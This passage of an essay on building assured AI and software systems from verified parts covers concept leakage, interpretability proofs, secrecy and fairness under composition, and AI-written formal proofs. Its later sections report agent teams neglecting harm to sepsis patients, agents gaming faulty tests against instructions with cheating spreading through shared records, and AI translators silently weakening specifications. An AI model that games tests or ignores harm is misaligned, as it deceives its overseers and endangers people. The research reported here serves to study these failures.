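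*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes anchoring, which needs far fewer labels than full supervision. It reports that remedies without any concept labels work only in limited settings and fail on harder benchmarks. There is also some evidence that how designers connect rules to networks matters. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) encode rules and constraints in a single matrix and find that such choices are critical to reducing shortcuts.

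According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, researchers have tried four kinds of remedy on the realistic scenes in the driving data, including concept labels and anchoring, but none removed every shortcut.

A precaution that takes fewer resources is to train several systems on the same decisions and compare their concepts. If some swap pedestrians and red lights and others don't, engineers have reason to distrust those two concepts. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the systems may have learned the same shortcut. Engineers can also try to relabel the concepts after training, which works if the network has only swapped their names but not if it has merged two concepts into one.

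### Extra information in concept scores

A network trained on labelled concepts can still pass on information that the labels don't describe. Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues named in 2020, predict labelled concepts and then make a decision from those predictions alone. The predictions are usually scores between 0 and 1. Suppose the score for "pedestrian" is 0.98 on wet roads and 0.99 on dry ones. Both scores indicate a pedestrian, but the decision stage can learn to use the difference to tell whether the road is wet. Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that concept scores do carry such extra information, and that the obvious remedies don't fully prevent it.

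This effect, called concept leakage, matters for contracts because an engineer who proves something about the second stage may assume that it receives a yes or a no, when its behaviour depends on the score's second decimal place. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 prevents this, but it reduces accuracy if the named concepts leave out something the decision needs. Havasi and colleagues therefore proposed in 2022 to round the scores and send the missing information through a separate channel. Engineers then know that the extra information exists, although its content is still unnamed.

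Dividing a network into modules doesn't ensure that each module does a recognisable job. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) searched ordinary networks for the parameters responsible for particular operations and found that the networks often didn't reuse parameters where a programmer would have reused a subroutine. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) built modular networks for artificial tasks with a known correct division of labour. Modules that specialised correctly performed better, but training the whole network at once often didn't produce that specialisation.

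Later work on reasoning shortcuts suggests one reason learned parts may not keep their assigned meaning. If many divisions of labour lead to equally good decisions, rewarding good decisions does not favour the division the designer intended. As with reasoning shortcuts, fixing this requires the designer to supply information about what each part should do.

### When one part changes

Even if a part has the right meaning when engineers install it, later training can change that meaning or one that another part depends on.

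Sculley and colleagues described the second problem in 2015, in a paper on maintaining machine-learning systems at Google. Their principle was "changing anything changes everything". If one model learns to correct another's errors, improving the model being corrected can make the whole system worse.

The car from the earlier braking example needs 18 metres to stop at 15 m/s. Suppose its distance estimator always reads 2 metres too low, and a learned controller has learned by trial and error to brake at an estimate of 16 metres. The true distance is then 18 metres, so the car just stops in time. If an engineer installs a perfect estimator, the controller still brakes at an estimate of 16 metres, but this is now the true distance, and the car hits the obstacle at about 5.5 m/s (20 km/h).

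The controller works only if the estimate is at least 2 metres too low, which a perfect estimator doesn't guarantee. A contract that stated this assumption would have exposed the problem, but nobody wrote it down because the controller acquired it in training. If engineers tested the two parts together and then wrote "accurate estimate" in the contract, the contract would be false from the start.

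Further training can also spread an existing mistake. In an example from the overview by Marconato and colleagues, a network that confuses pedestrians with red lights then has to learn a new rule about stop signs. Since stop signs also mean "stop", it may learn to treat them as red lights too.

*Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms* (Bychkov, 2026) proposes that a contract for a learning part should hold throughout learning. In the proposed swarm, each drone adjusts its own controller many times a second, a shared coordination policy changes every few seconds, and every 10 to 100 seconds a third process changes how the drones learn. Each level therefore receives inputs from parts that are still changing.

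For the slowest process, Bychkov defines a contract's robustness margin as the distance from the current parameters to the nearest ones that would break the contract. If an update moves the parameters by at most Δ, and Δ is less than the smallest margin m, no contract breaks, and afterwards

new margin ≥ m − Δ.

With m = 1 and Δ = 0.3, three updates are certainly safe. After that, the guaranteed margin is only 0.1, so engineers must measure the actual margin again before a fourth. The theorem covers one update at a time and doesn't show that a system can keep learning indefinitely without these checks.

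Another result gives a limit on how far the signals from the drones to the coordinator can drift between the coordinator's updates. If the signals change at most L times as much as the drones' parameters, and each of n updates moves those parameters by at most d, the signals move by at most L × n × d. With L = 2, n = 100 and d = 0.001, the limit is 0.2. This is the worst case, in which every update pushes in the same direction, so the real drift is usually smaller.

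Using a margin requires knowing which parameter values would break the contract. For a contract such as "reports every pedestrian", nobody can yet identify those values, since even checking the contract for one setting of the parameters is difficult. Bychkov illustrates the theorems with calculations for swarms of 10 to 100 drones but doesn't test them on a real swarm. Another proposed contract, which is more practical, freezes all the parameters that determine a drone's response to danger, so that learning elsewhere can't change its response to a given input. A frozen part can still fail if other parts start sending it unfamiliar inputs, as the last section explained.

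### Recovering meaning from a trained network

Researchers can also look for meaning after training instead of imposing it in advance. In mechanistic interpretability, they try to work out from a network's parameters what algorithm it follows. If their account is right, it should make the network easier to verify. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test. They used their explanation of a network to prove a lower limit on its accuracy, then measured how long the proof was and how close the limit came to the true accuracy.

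The researchers trained 151 small single-layer transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Average accuracy was 99.92%. They examined one network closely and then confirmed that the others worked the same way. The network gives each number a weight, known as attention, that is about 3.4 times the weight of the next lower number. It then copies the numbers into its output in proportion to these weights, so it usually outputs the largest.

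There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. A proof can run the network on all of them, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works. A shorter proof uses the network's structure. The output depends on a weighted average of contributions from the four numbers, so if the network is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on sequences that mix them. The shortest proofs rely on the explanation of how attention works instead of checking every set of three numbers, and they assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out.

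| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check simpler sequences | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than 5 percentage points lower. This is strong evidence that understanding a network's structure can make proofs much shorter. The third proof is 16 times shorter than the second, but its guarantee is another 25 points lower. The guarantee also depends on careful technique. Without one trick for combining two estimates, the third proof guarantees only 34.9%, and some of the 102 proof methods that Gross and colleagues tried guarantee almost nothing.

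The limits depended on the quality of the explanation as well as the length of the proof. The short proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of each number. This is very nearly true, since the strongest pattern in the relevant table of parameters is about 600 times as strong as the next. In networks that fit this assumption more closely, proofs of the same length tended to give better limits.

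### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle was the part of the network that the explanation didn't cover. The table that determines attention is a product of four smaller tables. Replacing the product with its strongest pattern causes little error. But the researchers simplified each of the four tables separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors. Their upper bound on the total error was then orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof gave no useful guarantee.

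Simply adding up privacy losses was too pessimistic for a similar reason. But in differential privacy, designers add the noise themselves, so they can prove that the losses tend to cancel. Nobody designed the leftover errors in a trained network, and Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short, understandable explanation exists for why these errors don't build up.

If they are right, this is a serious problem for premises 2 and 3. A network could behave well even though no short statements about its parts entail that it does. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. These could still be useful, but they would protect less against someone who searches for exceptions.

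Later work has moved to larger models without overcoming this obstacle. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that a more detailed explanation of networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic, gave a better limit for a proof of the same length. Those proofs, like the ones for the largest-number task, had to be written by hand for each network. The paper instead describes a general method of training a second network, called a crosscoder, to describe what happens in many layers of a model with one shared set of features, and then deriving a proof from that description.

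The proof passes an error limit from layer to layer. If a layer can stretch errors by a factor of K, then

error after the layer ≤ K × error before it + new error.

If each layer can double the error it receives (K = 2) and adds a new error of 0.01, the upper limit on the total error exceeds 10 after ten layers. The main experiments used a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. The method gave useful limits for single layers of one type, but none for the whole model.

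Much of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid this overlap helped. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of that crosscoder's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. However, stronger versions of this training made the crosscoder describe the model less accurately.

Ladner and Althoff have worked with larger models, of up to about 2 billion parameters, but they too verify one layer at a time. They also retrained the simpler network that stands in for one layer of GPT-2 to make it easier to verify, which reduced the proved limit on the difference between the network and the layer by about 90%. Even so, they could prove survival under synonym replacement for only two or three of the 20 leading features. In related work, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability (2026)* automates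 the search for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, with provable guarantees about the circuits it finds.

In a system of practical size, engineers who need a part to have a particular meaning currently have to impose that meaning. They can label the concept, train the part separately, measure how well it works in the conditions where it will run, and freeze it while other parts learn. On the driving data, this lowered performance by several points and still left many concepts wrong. It also works only for concepts that people can label reliably, so it suits "pedestrian" much better than "about to step into the road".

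## Properties that belong to the whole and to no part

Premise 3 can fail even if every part meets its statement and every output means what the designer intended. Sometimes the property we want is undefined for a single part, as "the two carts never meet in the aisle" is for one cart. Sometimes each part has the property but the combination doesn't. Sometimes the combination has it only if the parts meet stricter specifications than engineers would normally write. Critics of building from parts often treat these cases as the same, but they have different consequences. If stricter specifications are enough, Russell's approach still works but takes more work to apply.

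### Two harmless outputs that reveal a secret

Let s be a secret bit and r a bit set by a fair coin flip. Part A outputs s ⊕ r, where ⊕ ("exclusive or") gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. Part B outputs r.

| s | r | A outputs | B outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A outputs 1 half the time whatever the secret bit s is, so its output alone reveals nothing about s. B's output doesn't depend on s. But the two outputs match exactly when s is 0, so anyone who sees both can work out s.

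Here secrecy is defined for each part and each part has it perfectly, but the pair has none because the parts share r. If A used a coin flip that affected nothing else, its output would still look random to someone who knew everything B had output, and the pair would reveal no more than B does alone. A stricter specification that requires private randomness therefore still holds when the parts are combined. Differential privacy's addition rule similarly assumes fresh noise at each step, because an outsider could cancel shared noise by subtracting one result from another.

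### Requirements about sets of runs

The contracts described earlier can't express secrecy, because they apply to each run separately and no single run of A is a leak. An output of 1 reveals nothing about s if it was equally likely with the other value of s, and checking that requires looking at other runs.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009) coined the name for requirements of this kind in *Hyperproperties*. An ordinary property is a set of runs, and a system satisfies it if all the system's runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if its whole set of runs is one of those sets. "The average response time over all runs is under a second" is a hyperproperty, since one slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, also includes robustness requirements, which compare what a system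 does with two slightly different inputs.

Ordinary tools can check some hyperproperties. Observational determinism, a strict form of secrecy, requires that any two runs that look the same to an outsider at the start continue to look the same. Two runs are enough to expose a violation, so a verifier can run two copies of the system side by side and check that outsiders never see them diverge. Clarkson and Schneider prove that this method works with k copies for any requirement whose violations can always be exposed by k partial runs. The computation needed rises quickly with k because the copies' state counts multiply, as they do when different parts run together.

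### Which kinds of secrecy survive combination

McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, asked when secure systems combine into a secure system. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, gave a more general answer. McLean noted that Abadi and Lamport's rule for combining contracts doesn't cover secrecy, and worked out how composition affects four definitions of secrecy. Each definition concerns what an outsider who sees only public activity can rule out about secret activity.

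| Definition | What it requires | Survives when one system feeds another | Survives feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Any possible secret activity can accompany any possible public activity | Yes | Yes |
| Noninference | Deleting all secret activity from a possible run leaves a possible run | Yes | Yes |
| Generalised noninterference | Any possible secret inputs can accompany any possible public activity, though secret outputs may change | Yes | Not always |
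| Generalised noninference | Deleting the secret inputs leaves a possible run with the same public activity, though secret outputs may change | Yes | Not always |

McCullough's example shows how feedback can make a system leak information that neither of its parts leaks alone. Two offices forward every secret message they receive. When told to stop, an office with no messages in hand may publicly report "nothing pending", but it doesn't have to. An outsider watching one office can't tell whether anyone sent it secret messages, because it could have forwarded them all already. But if the offices forward to each other, a message circulates forever, and one office is always holding it. If both offices then report "nothing pending", the outsider can be sure that no secret message ever entered.

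In McLean's numerical example, an office with no message makes the report half the time, and each office alone works too fast for anyone to catch it holding a message, so neither leaks anything on its own. When the offices are connected in the loop, both reports appear 25% of the time if there is no message and never if there is one. A malicious program inside could use this difference to leak information slowly, at about a sixth of a bit per attempt.

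This happens because these definitions require certain runs to be possible, so that an outsider can't rule them out. Feedback removes runs, because each system's outputs must fit the other's inputs. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved when systems are combined without feedback, and gave a way to combine systems with feedback that also preserves it.

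Stricter definitions also help. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes restrictiveness, which still holds when any number of systems that have it are connected. McLean considers separability equally secure and simpler, but it applies only where public activity can't affect secret activity. Separability would rule out, for example, a system that logs public events and sends the log over a secret channel.

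### How a valid replacement can leak

Refinement normally lets an engineer replace a part safely, because the new part does only what the old specification allowed. This reasoning fails for some kinds of secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider describe a specification that lets a system output 0, 1 or a secret bit h. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever h is, so an outsider can't deduce h from the output. A system that always outputs h meets this specification but reveals the secret.

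Refinement is safe for a hyperproperty exactly when removing runs can never turn a system that satisfies it into one that doesn't. Observational determinism meets this condition because removing runs can't create a pair that look different. The three-way system violates observational determinism before any refinement, so an engineer who required that property would have rejected the design. The design also hid h poorly, since its output would equal h two-thirds of the time if it chose among its three options with equal probability.

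Trained parts are especially likely to have this problem. The concept leakage described in the last section is an example. Any choice a specification leaves open, such as the exact value of a score, can carry information.

### Fair parts, unfair whole

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, found similar failures for fairness. Their main definition uses a distance that measures how different two people are for the purposes of a task. A classifier is fair if the difference between any two people's chances of a good outcome is no larger than the distance between them. Equally qualified people are at distance zero, so they must have equal chances.

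Suppose an employer and a grocery service compete for one advertising slot. Ana and Ben are equally qualified for the job, and the employer bids to show each of them its advertisement with probability 0.8. Ana buys groceries online far more often than Ben, so the grocer bids for Ana with probability 0.9 and for Ben with probability 0.1. Each advertiser is fair by the standards of its own task. But the grocer pays more and wins whenever both bid, so the chances of seeing the job advertisement are

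Ana: (1 − 0.9) × 0.8 = 0.08, and Ben: (1 − 0.1) × 0.8 = 0.72.

Ben is nine times as likely to see it. Dwork and Ilvento prove that fair classifiers can fail like this for any two tasks that each distinguish between some people, whatever rule settles ties.

Their remedy changes only how the classifiers are combined. The website picks an advertiser at random, then runs only that advertiser's classifier. If both advertisers are equally likely to be picked, Ana and Ben each see the job advertisement with probability 0.4. But the slot is empty more often, and Ben's chance of seeing any advertisement falls from 0.82 to 0.45.

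Stricter specifications are enough in another of their examples, college admissions. A student cares most about getting in somewhere, which isn't a property of any one college. Suppose two colleges each admit Ana with probability 0.2 and Ben with probability 0.3, and the distance between the two applicants is 0.1. Their chances of at least one offer are 0.36 and 0.51. The difference, 0.15, is greater than 0.1, so the outcome is unfair by this definition. If each college admitted them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.7 instead, the difference would be only 0.07. More generally, fair colleges are also fair in combination if each admits every applicant with probability at least one half, though few selective colleges could agree to that.

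Fairness definitions based on group averages can raise false alarms. Suppose everyone in one group has a 75% chance of success at each of two attempts, while in another group half have a 50% chance and half are certain to succeed. Both groups average 75% for one attempt. The average chance of at least one success in two attempts is 93.75% in the first group and 87.5% in the second. This gap looks like discrimination, even though the differences between individuals' chances have shrunk. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing the components alone can't establish whether a system is fair or unfair.

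### Is safety a property of parts at all?

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that safety is a property of whole systems and that calling a component safe is meaningless without its context. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she gives the example of a valve, which can't be examined on its own to determine whether a chemical plant is safe.

A governor that limits a warehouse cart to 4 metres per second is adequate if people come into view 10 metres away, but inadequate if shelves hide them until they are 4 metres away. The governor is the same in both warehouses, so safety can't be a property of the governor alone.

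But once engineers have modelled how the parts interact, they can turn the hazard into constraints on parts. With the same brakes, detector and walking speed as before, a cart moving at v metres per second and a person walking towards it together cover

v²/6 + 0.87v + 0.4 metres

before the cart stops. This is less than 4 metres if v is at most 2.7. "Never exceed 2.7 metres per second beside the shelves" is a requirement on the governor alone, and a verifier can check it without knowing anything about warehouses.

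Leveson's own method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, takes a similar approach. Analysts start with the harms they want to prevent, map which people and machines control which others, look for control actions that would be dangerous in some circumstances, and write constraints to prevent them. So Leveson and the advocates of proof largely agree about what to do with a constraint once it is found. But Leveson argues that finding it requires studying the whole, and that a proof about a part will not reveal an interaction the analysts missed. For example, if workers come to trust the carts and start jogging across the aisles at 3 metres per second, the governor still meets its specification, but the cart needs about 5 metres.

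Bloomfield and Rushby expect such omissions to be more common with AI, because abilities such as using language involve a system more deeply in the lives of the people around it. They cite Jatho and colleagues, who applied Leveson's method to an AI system for monitoring prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found hazards in both that nobody had recognised.

### When teams of agents neglect safety

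Experiments on teams of AI agents show that much can depend on interactions nobody has modelled. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Meeting the 95% target meant catching at least 27 of them, which costs at least $1,445 per patient on average. The software could not meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

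Each team had eight programmers and a manager who divided the work into eight modules. With the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for software written by teams than for software written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. But on a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, the most capable model had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of single agents, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

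Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often than single agents did, and when they noticed that it would harm patients, they more often ignored the problem or left it to someone else. Across all the models, single agents beat teams by an average of 24 points. After the researchers allowed for whether any agent had tested the software, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference was about 4 points, which could be chance. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the language model that labelled the agents' behaviour had access to each run's outcome. For the recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

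Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any module, and to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing the work. On the sepsis task, this raised scores by an average of 32 points over ordinary teams.

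Catching sepsis is a property of the whole software and is undefined for a single module, so every programmer could complete their assigned module correctly and the software could still miss patients with sepsis. Giving one agent a stricter specification that refers to the whole software fixed the problem. This is good evidence both for Leveson's view and for the reply to it.

### When cheating spreads

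Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether agents follow a rule, a property that is well defined for a single agent. Agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code to get around the tests and told them to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. Across 17 experiments, Vaid collected 20,111 submissions from agents running on six commercial models.

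Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Experiments with planted records confirmed that seeing the accepted cheat caused the difference. For an older model, gpt-4.1, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 9% to 86%.

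Catching cheats gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record cheated anyway. After an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

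The 7% figure described agents that had never seen an accepted cheat, so this is not a clear case of a property that each part has and the combination loses. In the language of contracts, the agents' good behaviour depended on an unwritten assumption about the shared record. Agents that follow the rule whatever the record contains would stay honest in any team, since a team can't cheat unless some member does. Stricter specifications are therefore enough in principle, and one model came close to meeting them. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. But 84 clean trials show with 95% confidence only that it cheats less than about 3.5% of the time, which would still allow nine cheats in a network of 256.

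### When each agent serves a different person

The agents in these teams at least had a common task. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent a different user and made the users share a scarce resource. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios and compared the separate agents with a single coordinating agent that served every user.

In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The score was the value of the finished jobs as a percentage of the highest possible value. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator reached 64%, agents that could message each other reached 30%, and agents that couldn't reached 7%. Agents in larger teams were often passive. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents in teams of four took any action, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen.

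More communication didn't always help. In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, where agents had to find urgent appointments, teams without direct messaging did at least as well as teams with it for four of the five models. The teams without it could still share information through patients' notes.

Good use of a shared budget is undefined for an agent that knows about only one user's jobs, much as mutual exclusion is undefined for one process. Rules for individual agents still recovered much of the loss. At the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from other callers, and book before ending the call. Success with Opus 5 rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

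The group's food orders and travel bookings had a more mechanical problem. Other agents nearly always sent a user's special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received it before committing in only 47–67% of cases. The researchers changed the checkout tool so that it would not proceed while messages were unread, then reran orders and bookings that had failed. With Opus 5, 73% of them met the request, compared with 46% in reruns without the change. The change constrains one ordinary piece of software, and engineers could verify it without understanding the agents.

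These remedies need somebody with authority over the shared tools or over every agent's instructions. Paliskara and colleagues point out that there may be no such person when different people's agents happen to share a workspace.

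## From proved parts to an assured system

Premise 5 requires the assumptions behind a proof to hold where the system runs. Whether they do is now the main practical question for ordinary software, because AI has made proofs much easier to produce. The team behind seL4, the operating-system kernel that Russell and colleagues cited in 2015, spent about 20 person-years on proofs for some 8,700 lines of code. In 2026, AI agents wrote far longer proofs in weeks. An engineer may have a correct proof about a part without knowing what it establishes about the system in use.

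### Proofs by the million lines

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026), the proofs ran to 180 million lines.

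The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by fuzzing, which means running software on huge numbers of partly random inputs. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes a block of bytes to some of the library's functions. Claude turned these tests into theorems about every input. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the terms, which amount to this for each of the 239 entry points:

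> If the input is under 64 MB and the machine behaves as modelled, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

The modelled machine has a RISC-V processor, a version of Linux and a fixed amount of memory, and runs a single-threaded program that contains all its library code. The Rocq proof checker confirmed the proofs, but some targets remain unproved. Claude also patched bugs it found during the work.

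The theorem rules out crashes but not wrong answers, so an image decoder could satisfy it and still decode every picture incorrectly. It also covers only one caller, the entry point. Suppose a library function is safe only if the caller has set the buffer's size, and the fuzz test always does so. An application that skips this step can still crash. A contract for the library alone would have to state what every caller must do, and these theorems don't include such a contract.

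The modelled machine also differs from the ones most people use, as Anthropic acknowledges in a passage quoted in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026). Most users run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, the usual Linux system library, while Claude's proofs are about RISC-V code with a simpler library called musl. For example, musl's function for comparing two pieces of text compiles to 14 RISC-V instructions with 4 jumps, while the version glibc selected on Leip's x86 test machine has 316 instructions with 45 jumps.

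Leip's team has since published a proof for a complete x86 program with glibc. It assumes one specific processor, an operating system that always grants certain memory requests, and no interference from outside the program. The theorem also allows the program to crash before its main code begins.

Google DeepMind's project is about secrecy, which is much harder to specify than the absence of crashes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that proved properties of the ARM machine code of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. One property is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become private again after such a theft. The agents also proved that the initial key exchange stays secret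 and that the parties can authenticate each other.

The announcement *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes these as Signal's core cryptographic protections. But the proof covers a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of libsignal, according to *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026).

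The Signal proof has about 6.5 million lines, which nobody needs to read because a small checker called the Lean kernel verifies them. But people do have to trust the about 26,000 lines it rests on, which contain the specifications and a model of the processor. These lines would fill more than 500 pages at 50 lines a page, and a mistake in them could make the whole proof irrelevant.

All of this work is about conventional code. It makes premise 4 much easier to satisfy for governors, guards and the tools an agent uses, but it doesn't show that a trained detector recognises people.

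### Correct proofs of the wrong thing

Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker will reject it and make the model try again. That is right about proofs, but no checker can reject a specification for being the wrong one. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof doesn't settle whether the formal model matches the real program or whether the theorem expresses what people wanted.

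AI systems often write formal models that don't match the code. *SysMoBench* (2025) tests whether AI can model real system code in TLA+, a specification language that Amazon and Microsoft use. Tolmach and Klaus report that leading AI systems' models scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for conformance to the code.

When the benchmark's researchers asked Claude to model Etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across several computers, it essentially reproduced the textbook version of Etcd's underlying algorithm. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. In a model of ZooKeeper, a similar program, each server kept every vote it had received, but the real code overwrites a server's old vote with its new one. An engineer could have a flawless proof about either model and still learn nothing reliable about the program from it.

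A faulty specification can be harder to notice. *FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark by Cornish and colleagues, tests whether AI translates mathematical reasoning into formal statements faithfully, including reasoning that is wrong. A faithful translation of a false step should be false too. One test uses this step:

> 3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51.

The correct answer is 9 × 5 = 45. An AI translator called Kimina wrote the step as a theorem in which x must be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable, because anything follows from an impossible hypothesis. According to Tolmach and Klaus, every specially trained translator in the study made changes like this without flagging them, and the ones that were best at translating correct statements did so most often.

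This is the same defect as a contract whose assumptions no environment can meet. Engineers can guard against it by requiring an example that satisfies all the assumptions. Over the real numbers, x ≈ 1.465 is such an example, but no natural number works, so the requirement would expose the problem. It won't catch an assumption that is possible but rarely true, such as that nobody in a warehouse ever hurries.

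A specification can also be too weak. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a published method for generating verified Python programs, using Claude Opus 4.7 and Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On 164 simple problems with ten attempts each, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved only properties such as termination. Just 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately written specification.

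Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report such results, not the method, which was never meant to prove the programs correct. Their check is also crude because it tests only for a reference to the separate specification, so it rejects a meaningful postcondition written directly into the program.

Vempaty and colleagues then examined their own system, which requires a reference of this kind in every component. On two sets of problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. They use these failures as a rough measure of how often specifications miss what people wanted, but a failed test doesn't prove that the specification was at fault. In one of their examples of a weak specification, the program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the answer is not negative, so a program that always returns 0 satisfies it.

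Using another AI to review specifications provides only limited assurance. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications that AI had written. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) asked models to assess translations without the context and background assumptions. Some translations could not be judged faithful or unfaithful without this information, and OpenAI's Astra recognised only 28.2% of those cases as undecidable.

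Several teams therefore use AI only for steps that a checker can check. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) use conventional tools to translate program code into the language of the proof, and use AI only to find the proof. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how AI agents at Microsoft write the proofs while people concentrate on reviewing the formal versions of published standards and the main properties. This works well for cryptography because experts have already agreed on detailed standards, whereas no such standard defines what counts as a pedestrian.

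Working directly on machine code, as Anthropic and DeepMind did, removes the need to trust the programming language and the compiler. But Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that a lot still has to be right, including the models of the processor and of Linux. Keles recommends stating which properties of which program have been proved, instead of talking about "verified software".

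### Where verified systems have failed

Earlier verified systems show where faults remain when the proofs are sound. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems in which several computers cooperate: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results:

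| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the operating system and network | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

Chapar's proof, for example, assumed that the network would never deliver a message twice. But the connecting code used UDP, an internet protocol that allows duplicates, and a duplicate could make the stored data inconsistent. Fonseca and colleagues then built a testing tool that focuses on the boundary between verified and unverified code and could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

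Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, generated random C programs and compared the results from different compilers. They reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested at some point produced wrong code without warning, including CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve a program's meaning.

CompCert's wrong-code bugs were in its front end, which had no proof. The researchers found none in its optimising stages after about six years of processor time, although those stages had faults in all the other compilers they tested. They also found that CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor didn't limit the size of a number stored inside an instruction, so CompCert could generate instructions that don't exist. The assembler, which turns CompCert's output into machine code, rejected them, so the mistake caused no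 silent error.

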